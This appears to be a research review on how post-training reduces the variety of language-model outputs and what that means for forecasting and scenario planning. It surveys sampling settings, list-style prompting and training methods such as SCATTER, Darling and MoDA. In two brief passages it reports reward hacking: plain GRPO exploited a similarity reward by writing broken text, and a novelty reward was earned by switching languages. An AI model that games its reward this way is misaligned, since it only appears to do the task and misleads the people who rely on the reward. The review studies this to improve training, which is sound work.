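| SCATTER | 8.55 | 30.26 | 9.14 | 14.6 |

Plain GRPO doubled the chance that a single response contained a real event, but it did no better than the original model when 16 responses were taken together. By the paper's measure, the 160 hypotheses contained only one or two distinct ideas. A planner who read only one response would have preferred the GRPO model to the original, but SCATTER would have been the better choice for seeing a range of futures.

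Chang and colleagues report that plain GRPO exploited its similarity reward and produced "linguistically broken" text as well as repetition. The collapse from 8.1 to 1.4 therefore mixes a loss of variety with a loss of readable answers, and the study doesn't separate them. The result is good evidence that rewarding average similarity is dangerous, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because a reward that broken text could not satisfy might have left more variety.

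The count of unique hypotheses probably exaggerates the repetition as well. If the GRPO model had given the same prediction in every response, 16 responses would have found no more real events than one, but they found more than twice as many. Either some hypotheses differed in ways that the embedding missed, or the judge was inconsistent. With a different encoder, the percentage of unique hypotheses rose from 5.07 to 24.45 for the original model and from 9.14 to 28.41 for SCATTER, so SCATTER's relative advantage shrank from 80% to 16%. Plain GRPO remained far behind both.

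SCATTER's Pass@16 is modestly higher than the original Qwen's, at 138 questions compared with 118. The mix of questions it got right changed more. On the 335 questions that GPT-4o-mini had failed in every round, SCATTER found a real event for 75 and the original Qwen for 36. By subtraction, SCATTER succeeded on 63 of the other 121 questions and the original Qwen on 82. SCATTER therefore did better on outcomes that GPT-4o-mini overlooked and worse on more obvious ones, which could make it more useful to a scenario planner than to a forecaster.

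More variety did not always mean more correct hypotheses. When the researchers removed the validity weighting from the diversity rewards, Qwen produced about 28 unique hypotheses per question, but Pass@16 fell to 19.3. When they kept the weighting but removed either of the two diversity rewards, Pass@16 rose to 33.1 and the number of unique hypotheses fell by about half.

For Llama, however, plain GRPO raised Pass@16 from 21.7 to 28.3, even though the number of unique hypotheses fell just as sharply. With SCATTER, Pass@16 reached 31.4.

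### Results on a different set of questions

Chang and colleagues also tested the models on 90 questions from another dataset, OpenEP, without training on it.

| Version | Qwen: Pass@1 | Qwen: Pass@16 | Llama: Pass@1 | Llama: Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.00 | 32.22 | 18.26 | 33.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.00 | 20.00 | 6.81 | 25.56 |
| Plain GRPO | 5.49 | 13.33 | 2.85 | 5.56 |
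| SCATTER | 9.65 | 35.56 | 7.36 | 25.56 |

Every trained version did worse than the original model on a single response, and most of that drop came with supervised fine-tuning. Over 16 responses, SCATTER did better than the original Qwen by three questions out of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. On Llama, it did worse than the original by seven questions. Plain GRPO did much worse with both models, and its Llama version produced only one unique hypothesis in 160. These results suggest that SCATTER prevents much of the damage from plain GRPO, but they don't show that it improves on the original model.

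The similarity reward has another weakness, which also affects SCATTER. It counts only events that happened as valid, so a plausible future that did not occur is rewarded only if its text resembles one that did. Restating the news background can also raise similarity. In the published example about Orbán and Putin, none of SCATTER's ten hypotheses mentions Putin, and several repeat background such as Orbán stressing the urgency of the war. The original model's list addresses the talks, although it includes the strange idea that Putin offers military help to Kyiv.

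This is one randomly chosen response, but the overall scores have a similar pattern. The original Qwen gave a hypothesis whose text closely resembled a real event on 20.6% of questions, and SCATTER did so on 41.9%. The judge model found a correct hypothesis on 25.9% of questions for Qwen and 30.3% for SCATTER, a much smaller gain. Much of what SCATTER learned may therefore be how to write text that resembles news about the subject.

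### Enumerating outcomes instead of sampling them

*Polyscene* avoids the sampling problem by searching for scenarios with a planning program that contains no language model. An analyst describes the situation as a set of facts, lists the events that can happen, and states what each event requires and changes. The analyst also chooses the drivers and a limit on the number of events. The program returns one scenario for every combination of driver values that satisfies the criteria and can be reached within the limit. It assigns no probabilities, so it finds unfamiliar futures as easily as familiar ones.

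The researchers tested the program on six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The scenarios started on 1 January 2021, and the researchers estimated relations between the countries at that point mainly from a week of news. Each driver was whether one of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. With a limit of five events, the program found eight scenarios, in which five different pairs went to war.

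Three of those wars had happened by January 2026: Russia with Ukraine, Iran with Israel, and Iran with the United States. The other two, Iran with Ukraine and Russia with the United States, had not. The program left ten other pairs at peace, and none of them fought. Someone choosing five pairs at random would include all three real wars about 2% of the time. However, the researchers built the model after the wars had happened, so the test can't show that an analyst in 2021 would have written the same rules.

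The set missed some combinations. The Russia–Ukraine war overlapped with both of Iran's wars, but the limit of five events was too low for the necessary wars to start together. Raising the limit to seven increased the number of scenarios from eight to 11 and added the overlap of the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–US wars.

A second test covered four shipping routes and the manufacturers or refiners that depend on them. The drivers were whether the route was closed, whether ships diverted, and whether a manufacturer or refiner stopped production. Each route's set contained three outcomes.

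| Route | What happened | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | A grounded ship closed the canal in March 2021 and some ships diverted | Yes, but the researchers had used this event to set the program's thresholds |
| Suez Canal | Ships diverted after attacks in the Red Sea from December 2023 | Yes, but with a blockage as the cause |
| Suez Canal | European factories stopped production in January 2024 | No |
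| Port of Baltimore | A bridge collapse closed the port in March 2024 and ships diverted | Yes |
| Panama Canal | Drought led one shipping line to move cargo by rail in 2024 | Only as a diversion by sea after a blockage |

None of the three outcomes for the Strait of Hormuz had occurred by January 2026. The researchers suggest that with a higher event limit, the model could reach the factory stops at Suez. But they still found three outcomes with limits of six and seven, so the model would need an even longer chain or different rules.

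The program's main limitation is that its coverage is complete only within a model that someone has to build by hand. The shipping version required 17 kinds of event drawn from five sources. In the Panama result, the analyst had not included a rail link among the possible events, so no search could have found the cargo trains. A language model might well mention the railway, but a narrowed one might do so too rarely for anyone to notice.

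### Simulated populations

Some planners want to know how customers or voters would react to a scenario. Researchers have studied this through silicon sampling, in which a language model answers a survey as many different people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey. The simulated answers varied less on every question and had only about 24% of the human variance overall. The share was much higher, about two-thirds, for attitudes to homosexuality in Singapore.

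Averages can hide a complete loss of some answers. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) studied questions that allow several choices and found options that no simulated respondent chose. If, for example, a few real customers would cancel their contracts after a route closes but no simulated customer does, a planner may never consider a scenario in which customers leave.

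These results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the narrowing, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cautions that earlier research doesn't establish RLHF as the cause either. The paper explains that survey researchers treat a person's answer as partly random, so two people with the same description can answer differently. A model that gives its best guess for each description leaves that variation out. If the descriptions explain a quarter of the variance in people's answers, perfect best guesses will keep only that quarter. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026) found reduced variance in conventional statistical models of Taiwanese voters too, and found that the effects of safety training differed greatly between families of language models.

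The severity also depends on the model. Skobelev and colleagues tested four models on opinion surveys, and one was close to the human level of diversity before any further training.

A simulated population used for planning may need to include rare people, even if that makes them more common than they are in reality. Paglieri and Cross (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that most methods try to match the typical population and so overlook unusual people who could have large effects. They used a language model to improve a program that writes descriptions of people, rewarding the program for covering a wide range of traits and opinions. The resulting populations were more diverse on six measures. In tests, they also matched real distributions of traits better than populations designed to match human statistics.

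### Wargames

Wargames are closer to scenario planning because each run produces a sequence of events. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which language models played eight countries over a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. No model de-escalated over the course of a simulation, yet the researchers found no predictable pattern in the escalation. Because the details varied, a planner who read several runs might think they covered a wide range of futures, although none included a crisis that calmed down.

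Payne's simulated nuclear crises had a similar gap. The models sometimes reduced their violence under pressure, but they never made concessions or withdrew, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Real governments do back down, as the Soviet Union did when it removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes a model's decisions. The models' decisions can therefore vary from run to run and still never include an important outcome.

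*Human vs. Machine* (2024) is more informative because it compared models with human experts in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But the newer models differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides post-training, and a mismatch can mean too much variety as well as too little. All three models are now old.

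*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne's own account, points out that models can play thousands of games, far more than humans could. If a model never withdraws in 1,000 games, the coverage formula gives 95% confidence that it withdraws less than about 0.3% of the time. As with repeated forecasts, that figure describes the model, not real governments.

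## How much can prompting and sampling restore?

Users can recover much of a model's lost variety without retraining it, mainly by asking for many answers in a single response. Changing the sampling settings does less, because they only reshape the model's existing probabilities. Neither method makes those probabilities correct, so a forecaster still has to estimate them separately.

### Temperature

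Temperature is easiest to understand when it applies to whole outcomes. A temperature of T raises each outcome's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling.

The table shows the effect on two models. Model A, the narrowed model from the earlier sections, ranks the endings correctly. In model B, training has made naval escorts the most common answer.

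| How the closure ends | True probability | A, temperature 1 | A, temperature 2 | B, temperature 1 | B, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides negotiate a reopening | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Warships escort traffic through | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| One side gives up the blockade | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| An outside power takes over the route | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
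| Shipping companies abandon the route for good | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Sampling at temperature 2 brings model A's probabilities close to the true ones. In the simple model of typicality bias, the right temperature reverses the narrowing exactly. Model B still gives the wrong ending the highest probability, because temperature never changes the ranking of outcomes. A higher temperature would only move the probabilities of all five endings towards 0.20. At temperature 2, model B's expected Brier score is 0.81, slightly worse than the 0.80 from treating the endings as equally likely. A forecaster who sees only the answers can't tell which kind of model produced them.

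In a real system, temperature applies to each next token, which is cruder because the result depends on how answers are worded. Suppose the first token settles the whole answer, and the model has one way to write "negotiation", with probability 0.6, and four ways to write "escorts", with probability 0.1 each. At temperature 2, the total probability of escorts rises from 0.40 to 0.62, making it more likely than negotiation only because the model has more ways to write it.

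Raising the temperature can also make answers incoherent. In another invented example, two sensible tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.199 at every step, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.001. At temperature 1, about 90% of 100-token answers contain no nonsensical tokens. At 1.2, the nonsensical tokens' share rises to 1.3% per step, and only 26% of answers contain none. At 1.5, their share is 15%, and almost every answer contains at least one.

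### Nucleus sampling and min-p

Many systems therefore discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, such as a tenth.

These rules can make rare outcomes impossible. If the first token settles the ending in model A, nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps only the three most likely endings, whose probabilities total 0.97, so the other two never appear. Min-p at 0.1 also removes those two, because their probabilities are below its threshold of 0.068. If the system applies a temperature of 2 first, nucleus sampling keeps four endings and min-p keeps all five. A planner looking for rare endings should therefore check which cutoff a system uses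 by default.

In May 2026, Banayeeanzade and colleagues traced the limits of these methods to two faults in models' next-token probabilities. One is poor order, where some valid tokens rank below invalid ones. The other is poor shape, where a few valid tokens have most of the probability and the rest are mixed with invalid tokens in a long tail. Raising the temperature then moves much of the probability to the invalid tokens in the tail.

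They separated the two faults with tasks whose valid answers are all known. When a model had to name a random US state, a cutoff based only on the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full validity and full diversity. The model had therefore ranked valid tokens above invalid ones, and the ordinary rules failed because they cut in the wrong place. When the task was to write random digits, even this cutoff did not achieve both full validity and full diversity.

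For stories, the researchers used a judge model to label tokens as valid, then sampled only from the valid ones for the first two steps. This gave an average embedding distance of 0.40 between stories. At their best settings, top-k reached 0.33, min-p 0.29, and nucleus sampling 0.25, which was the same as sampling with no cutoff. The margins on these scores were 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking of top-k, min-p and nucleus sampling is uncertain. Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better than smaller ones.

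The loss grows with the length of the answer. Under simplified assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the researchers prove that if nearly every answer must be valid, each point where valid answers diverge cuts diversity by roughly half or more, so ten such points leave about a thousandth of the possible diversity. Their measure treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which a forecaster wouldn't want, but the result suggests that sampling settings will help less with long scenarios than with short answers that only state the ending. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* also gives reason to doubt that changing token probabilities is enough, because it locates part of the collapse in the model's internal states.

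### Listing many answers in one response

A model can avoid repeating itself if it lists its answers in one response. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, measured how much this helps. They collected 50 answers to each open-ended prompt, asking for one answer at a time, two at a time, or all the answers the model could think of.

The measure, diversity coverage, is the total quality score of the distinct answers divided by the total for 50 distinct, perfect answers. The table gives the averages when a model chosen at random from 18 open models answers each prompt.

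| Answers requested per response | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality out of 10 | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for all the answers in one list doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered their quality, and answers later in a list tended to be worse. On another set of prompts, listed answers were about a third as long as answers requested one at a time. A planner can get full-length scenarios by asking for a list of short endings, then asking for a scenario about each ending in a separate conversation.

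A model can also propose answers one at a time while seeing the earlier ones. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, by Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, found that both this method and listing several answers in one response gave more diverse answers than independent runs at the same budget. Lists eventually run out of new answers, though. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* notes that methods designed for small sets of answers start to produce repeats in a longer search.

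### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling adds probabilities to the list. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a method with these steps:

1. The user asks for several responses, often five, each with a numerical probability. The user can request samples from the full distribution or only from its tails, for instance responses with a probability below 0.10.
2. The model writes the list. For the shipping route, it might give the five endings probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.
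3. If the task needs a single response, a program draws one from the list, either in proportion to the probabilities or with equal chances. In a proportional draw, a random number from 0.45 to 0.70 would select the second ending.

Drawing an event from the list outside the model avoids the problem gpt-4o had when it chose the same option in 200 separate calls. A wargame needs the draw because play has to continue from one event, but a scenario planner can skip it and keep the whole list.

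Zhang and colleagues explain the method through typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer more typical text. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters still gave higher helpfulness scores to the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability. If training amplifies this preference, a model asked for one joke will produce the most typical joke. When asked for a distribution of jokes, it should instead produce the most typical distribution, which may resemble the one it learned in pretraining.

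One test of verbalized sampling used Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version after each training stage. On poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4%, measured by embedding distance. After preference optimisation, the score was 10.8% when the model was asked for one poem at a time and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling therefore retained about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with less than a quarter when asking for one poem at a time.

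Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting, and larger models gained more diversity. The quality score for GPT-4.1's stories fell from 59.7 to 54.5 out of 100, while the score for stories by OpenAI's o3 rose from 70.7 to 71.5.

### Do the probabilities add anything?

Most of these comparisons change two things at once, because verbalized sampling involves requesting both a list and probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also tested plain lists, so the two effects can be separated. The human ratings in the table measure how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The last row covers 40 questions with many valid answers, such as "Name a US state", and gives the share of those answers that appeared in 100 responses.

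| Test | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Questions, valid answers covered | 10% | 64% | 67% |

For jokes and short answers, the list alone produced more than 90% of the gain. For stories, human raters saw almost no improvement in diversity until the model also gave probabilities. This could matter for scenarios, but the ratings cover only ten topics and one model per task. On the automatic measure, the same model's story diversity was 24.8% with single answers, 41.8% with a plain list and 49.0% with a list that included probabilities, so the list appeared to account for most of the gain on that measure.

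Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o. With 50 answers to each open-ended prompt, asking for a plain list gave a diversity coverage of 10.0% for Llama and 11.0% for GPT-4o. Also asking for probabilities lowered coverage to 9.2% and 8.7%. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, asking for probabilities raised Llama's coverage from 88.6% to 89.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8% to 84.3%. They concluded that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all possible answers, or slightly worse, and left it out of their main experiments.

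Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *PRISM* that verbalized sampling gave large gains over ordinary sampling with two small models. On one story-writing test, it raised Qwen's diversity from 30.2% to 42.1% and its quality score from 36.1 to 42.3. They did not test a list without probabilities, so their result shows that the whole method works but not that the probabilities help. There is strong evidence that asking for a list makes answers more varied, but the evidence that the probabilities add to this is mixed and comes mainly from creative writing.

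### Are the listed numbers forecasts?

The prompt asks for the probability of each response, not of the event it describes, which might limit how useful the listed probabilities are. News reports may discuss naval escorts far more often than a blockade that quietly ends, so typical answers about the closure could mention escorts more often than escorts occur.

Zhang and colleagues asked models to list all the US states with probabilities, averaged ten lists, and compared the results with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for giving every state an equal probability. This is good evidence that these probabilities can track how often people write about something. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that the test provides no evidence about how likely an event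 is to happen.

The closest test against real behaviour used 200 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to a charity. Zhang and colleagues had models play the potential donor and compared the donations with what people had actually given. The distance between the two distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.39 with ordinary prompting. It fell to 0.25 when a program drew each reply using the listed probabilities, and to 0.20 when the program gave each candidate reply an equal chance. The model also chose the number of candidates in the equal-chance version, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives no reason to trust the listed probabilities.

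Jhang reviews several tests on quiz questions. In one, asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities improved calibration on two datasets and worsened it on a third. In another study, the candidates' probabilities often summed to more than 1.

Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates of a single probability, before and after they received new information. Compared with asking for one estimate, this reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale in all 15 model set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most set-ups, the estimates also moved less in response to the new information. The correct probabilities were unknown, so the experiment can't show whether the more moderate estimates were better.

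Researchers have done even less testing on future events. Chandak and colleagues say that a forecaster should ideally report every guess that has a probability above zero, but they scored only one guess per question and left full lists to later work. Chang and colleagues compared lists with real events, but those lists contained no probabilities.

Estimating probabilities from how often a model gives each answer doesn't always work better than asking the model to state them. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), sampled frequencies were better calibrated than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, but more overconfident for GPT-5.4-nano. A team would need to test both methods on past questions with the model it intends to use.

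### Viewpoints, evidence and base-model drafts

A user can also vary the prompt. One run might describe the closure from an insurer's viewpoint, another from a naval officer's, and a third from a mediator's. *SimpleStrat* applies this idea more systematically through stratified sampling, which divides the possible answers into groups and samples from the groups. The method improved coverage by up to five times on questions with many valid answers. The paper's motivating example is a model that answered "rock" in 99 of 100 games of rock paper scissors.

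When a user assigns viewpoints to different runs, the share of runs that predict an outcome can't serve as its probability. If four of ten runs take a naval officer's viewpoint and only those four predict escorts, the 40% reflects the user's choice of viewpoints. Assigning viewpoints also doesn't reliably correct the probabilities that models state. Jhang cites a study of reasoning models in which stated probabilities clustered near 0 and 100%, and changing the persona or the temperature had little effect. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* likewise found that simple changes to sampling or prompting were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

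Varying the evidence may work better for forecasts. Eternis-Forecaster's answers seemed to come largely from the articles in its prompt, so giving each run a different selection of articles should produce different endings. The study didn't test this. But a run that sees only some of the evidence has less basis for judging probabilities, so this method suits the listing step.

Another option is to draft endings with a base model and have a post-trained model remove the incoherent ones. The user could begin a news report dated after the closure and let the base model write how the closure ended. However, many commercial developers don't offer a base model. Switching off a post-trained model's written reasoning is a poor substitute, because it restored little useful variety in Olmo 3.

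### Choosing among models

Different models may be best for different prompts. When Liu and colleagues used the single best of their 18 models for every prompt, diversity coverage was 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each prompt with hindsight would have raised it to 33.0%.

A router, a small classifier trained to predict from the prompt which model will do best, reached 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain. On prompts from a different collection, the same router was not significantly better than a single fixed model, although a version that represented the prompts differently was. The best version also uses each model's internal activations, which users of commercial models can't access.

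Pooling answers from the two best models left coverage on the test prompts unchanged at 23.8%. When the router picked two models for each prompt, coverage rose to 26.7%. In a trial on ten prompts, using more than two models gave no further gain.

The best single model overall, one of the smallest at 1 billion parameters, gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was only 3.0 out of 10. GPT-5.4 gave 27.0 distinct answers with a quality of 4.7, for a coverage of 21.1%. A forecasting team might prefer GPT-5.4's list, since someone has to read and check every ending. Adding a second model to the listing step is a separate decision from averaging different models' probabilities. Averaging can improve a forecast even when both models list the same endings.

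### A procedure for a forecasting team

These results suggest searching for possible outcomes and judging how likely they are in separate steps. None of the studies tested the full procedure below on real forecasts.

1. **Define the question.** The team writes down what would count as the end of the closure, which source will settle it and by what date. The prompt for forecasting agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) also starts with this step, because a forecast of the wrong quantity is useless however good the reasoning.
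2. **List the outcomes.** The team asks for all plausible endings in one response and repeats the request with other viewpoints, other articles and a second model. It also asks separately for unlikely endings. At this stage it ignores any probabilities in the lists.
3. **Merge duplicates.** Liu and colleagues go through the answers in order and keep each one only if it doesn't match an answer they have already kept. A classifier can do the first pass, but a person should check the result. The team then makes sure that the endings don't overlap and adds "something else" so that the list covers every possibility.
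4. **Assign probabilities.** In a new conversation, the team supplies the merged list and all the evidence, and asks for one probability per ending, with a total of 1. A new conversation is useful because post-trained models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. The team repeats this several times and averages the results. The number of times an ending appeared in the lists plays no part.
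5. **Check coverage.** The team compares the list with the ways similar closures ended and asks someone who hasn't seen it to suggest endings. If "something else" has a high probability, the team returns to the second step.

More runs can't reveal an outcome that the model never mentions. To find out how often the model misses the actual outcome, the team has to keep its lists and count how often the outcome fell under "something else" across many resolved questions.

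## Can training preserve diversity?

Training can preserve much of a model's diversity, and in several experiments answers became both better and more varied. Developers have tried changing the training data, the reward, the objective, the weights and the way a model explores. They have tested these methods mostly on surveys, stories, mathematics and puzzles. Only SCATTER, a reward for varied hypotheses about news events, has been tested on forecasts of real events. The closest test of any other method is a task in which models propose future scientific papers.

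### Fine-tuning on varied examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match its examples. It removed most of Olmo 3's diversity, but Olmo 3's examples came from a few other models. Skobelev and colleagues instead fine-tuned four models, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on thousands of people's answers to three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a question with its answer options.

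Once the four models had been trained on about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, their median collision ratios stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a model away from the human level. One model started near it, but its ratio on an American survey rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before recovering. On programming problems, two models began with more variety than human programmers and two with less, and all four moved towards the human level.

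A theorem explains why this should happen. If C(p) is the target's collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match, and C(q) is the model's, then

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

The proof uses pairs of independent answers, because a collision is a match between two answers. The collision probabilities of the model and the target can't differ by more than the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. The KL divergence for pairs is twice that for single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer KL divergence.

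The objective of supervised fine-tuning is to reduce this same KL divergence, so enough data from the target distribution must eventually correct the model's diversity. But the guarantee is loose. For the narrowed model of the shipping route, the KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.23, which guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.48, while the actual gap is 0.23. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, training would have to reduce the KL divergence to 0.0025.

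With less data, fitting errors tend to make a model repeat itself too often, because they raise the chance that two outputs match even when the errors cancel out on average. Noisy updates lower entropy in the same way. A model that starts out too varied can instead repeat itself too rarely. Skobelev and colleagues found both outcomes when they trained 20,000 small models on artificial languages with known probabilities.

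### Altered losses and annotated data

When the fine-tuning examples are few or narrow, developers can change the loss function. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the lost variety to a model that gives too little weight to rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets patterns from pretraining.

The TOFU loss builds on another loss, GEM, to reduce forgetting. The TOFU paper proves that GEM is equivalent to ordinary training on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. Suppose two continuations appear in the data in a ratio of 80 to 20, and the sharpening squares each probability and rescales them to sum to 1. Training stops changing the model's probabilities once the sharpened copy reaches 80 to 20, when the model's own are only 67 to 33. To reduce neglect, TOFU also uses focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. TOFU increased diversity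 across several models while keeping answer quality high.

TOFU needs no extra model, but it has a drawback for forecasters. At GEM's optimum, a model assigns a 67% probability to an outcome whose true probability is 80%, and focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. A model trained this way might mention more endings, but how often it produced each one would be a distorted estimate of that ending's probability.

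Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to teach a model how to answer without changing what it chooses to write about. Their method has three steps:

1. In pretraining, each document begins with short labels for features such as its topic and main action.
2. In fine-tuning, the examples have labels too, but the model learns only to write the response that follows them.
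3. In use, the model writes its own labels and then an answer that fits them.

In story writing, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Adding more examples to ordinary fine-tuning made the stories less varied. This is consistent with the survey experiment, because the extra examples covered a narrow range of responses, unlike the survey examples, which covered the full range of human answers.

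The method has to start in pretraining, so developers can't add it to a finished model. The labels also follow the proportions of the pretraining text. A forecasting version would probably name each outcome as often as people write about it, which may not be how often it happens.

### Rewarding answers for being different

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Darling, a form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much the answer differs from the others. The researchers sample eight answers to a prompt, and a trained classifier groups those with the same meaning. An answer's difference score is the share of the other seven that fall outside its group.

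In this invented example, all eight answers have a quality of 0.8.

| Ending named | Number of answers | Difference score | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated reopening | 5 | 3/7 | 0.34 |
| Naval escorts | 2 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| Abandoned route | 1 | 7/7 | 0.80 |

The average reward is 0.49, so training makes negotiation less likely and the other two endings more likely. If the endings stay equally good, this shift stops only when they are equally common. Equal frequencies would suit a planner who wants each ending once, but they would make counting answers useless for estimating probabilities.

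The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The next table gives the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which tests variety, and the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None added | 5.28 | 31.9 |
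| | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7 |
| | Darling | 5.49 | 55.2 |
| 70 billion parameters | None added | 2.95 | 44.6 |
| | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3 |
| | Darling | 4.26 | 80.4 |

The quality gains are impressive, but the diversity scores may overstate Darling's effect on diversity. Darling and NoveltyBench use classifiers trained on the same human labels, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that such classifiers label as different. Darling also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the step that made forecasting models overconfident. With the division restored, the smaller model gave only 3.35 distinct answers. Dropping the division without adding the difference score raised GRPO's count only from 2.08 to 2.28.

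Darling's main drawback is that it needs a classifier. For mathematics, Li, Zhang and colleagues had to train another one, using pairs of solutions that a 70-billion-parameter model had labelled. With this classifier, Darling beat GRPO by 8 to 10 percentage points on the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts. A simpler reward for unusual word sequences failed on the same problems because the model earned it by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

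### Giving one model several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model to answer differently under different numbered roles. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with instructions from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each answer earns one reward for quality and another for its distance from the most similar of the other five. Because only the most similar answer counts, five near-copies earn little of the second reward even if the sixth answer is very different.

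An answer gets the distance reward only if its quality passes a threshold. The researchers set this threshold for each prompt using five of the original model's answers. When they rewarded diversity alone, accuracy under the roles collapsed. A user who wants one ordinary answer leaves the role out.

The trained model named 40 different shades of blue when asked for one 100 times, while the original model, Qwen3-8B, named about 18. On open-ended chat prompts, the average embedding distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Average accuracy on seven general tests, run without the roles, rose from 63% to 73%.

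The extra variety isn't always useful. When asked for a book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles gave six different titles, but four had "night" in the name, and some don't often appear on such lists. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, MoDA tripled the distance between answers on NoveltyBench, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

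In the task closest to forecasting, a model reads some earlier papers and writes the title and abstract of a future paper that builds on them. MoDA raised the distance only slightly, from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly, from 4.25 to 3.96. Darling, trained on the same prompts, reached a distance of 0.54, but its quality score dropped to 2.33. Large gains on short creative prompts may therefore not carry over to questions where the answer must fit a body of evidence.

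MoDA also needs six answers per prompt and a separate reward model during training. Afterwards, a user has to run the model once for each role.

### Matching probabilities to rewards

Training for the highest average reward makes a model's answers less diverse because it reinforces common answers more than equally good rare ones. Sinha and colleagues remove this advantage with inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability.

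Suppose a closure has two possible endings, and a model names negotiation 90% of the time.

| | Negotiation | Escorts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability now | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Push on the logit, ordinary training | +0.018 | −0.018 |
| Push on the logit, scaled rewards | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Final probability, ordinary training | 1 | 0 |
| Final probability, scaled rewards | 0.6 | 0.4 |

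With scaled rewards, the push on an ending equals its reward minus the product of its probability and the sum of all the rewards. The push reaches zero when each ending's probability equals its share of the total reward. If both endings earned the same reward, scaling would bring them to 50% each. With equal rewards, ordinary training would push neither ending, so the 90% would change only through sampling noise.

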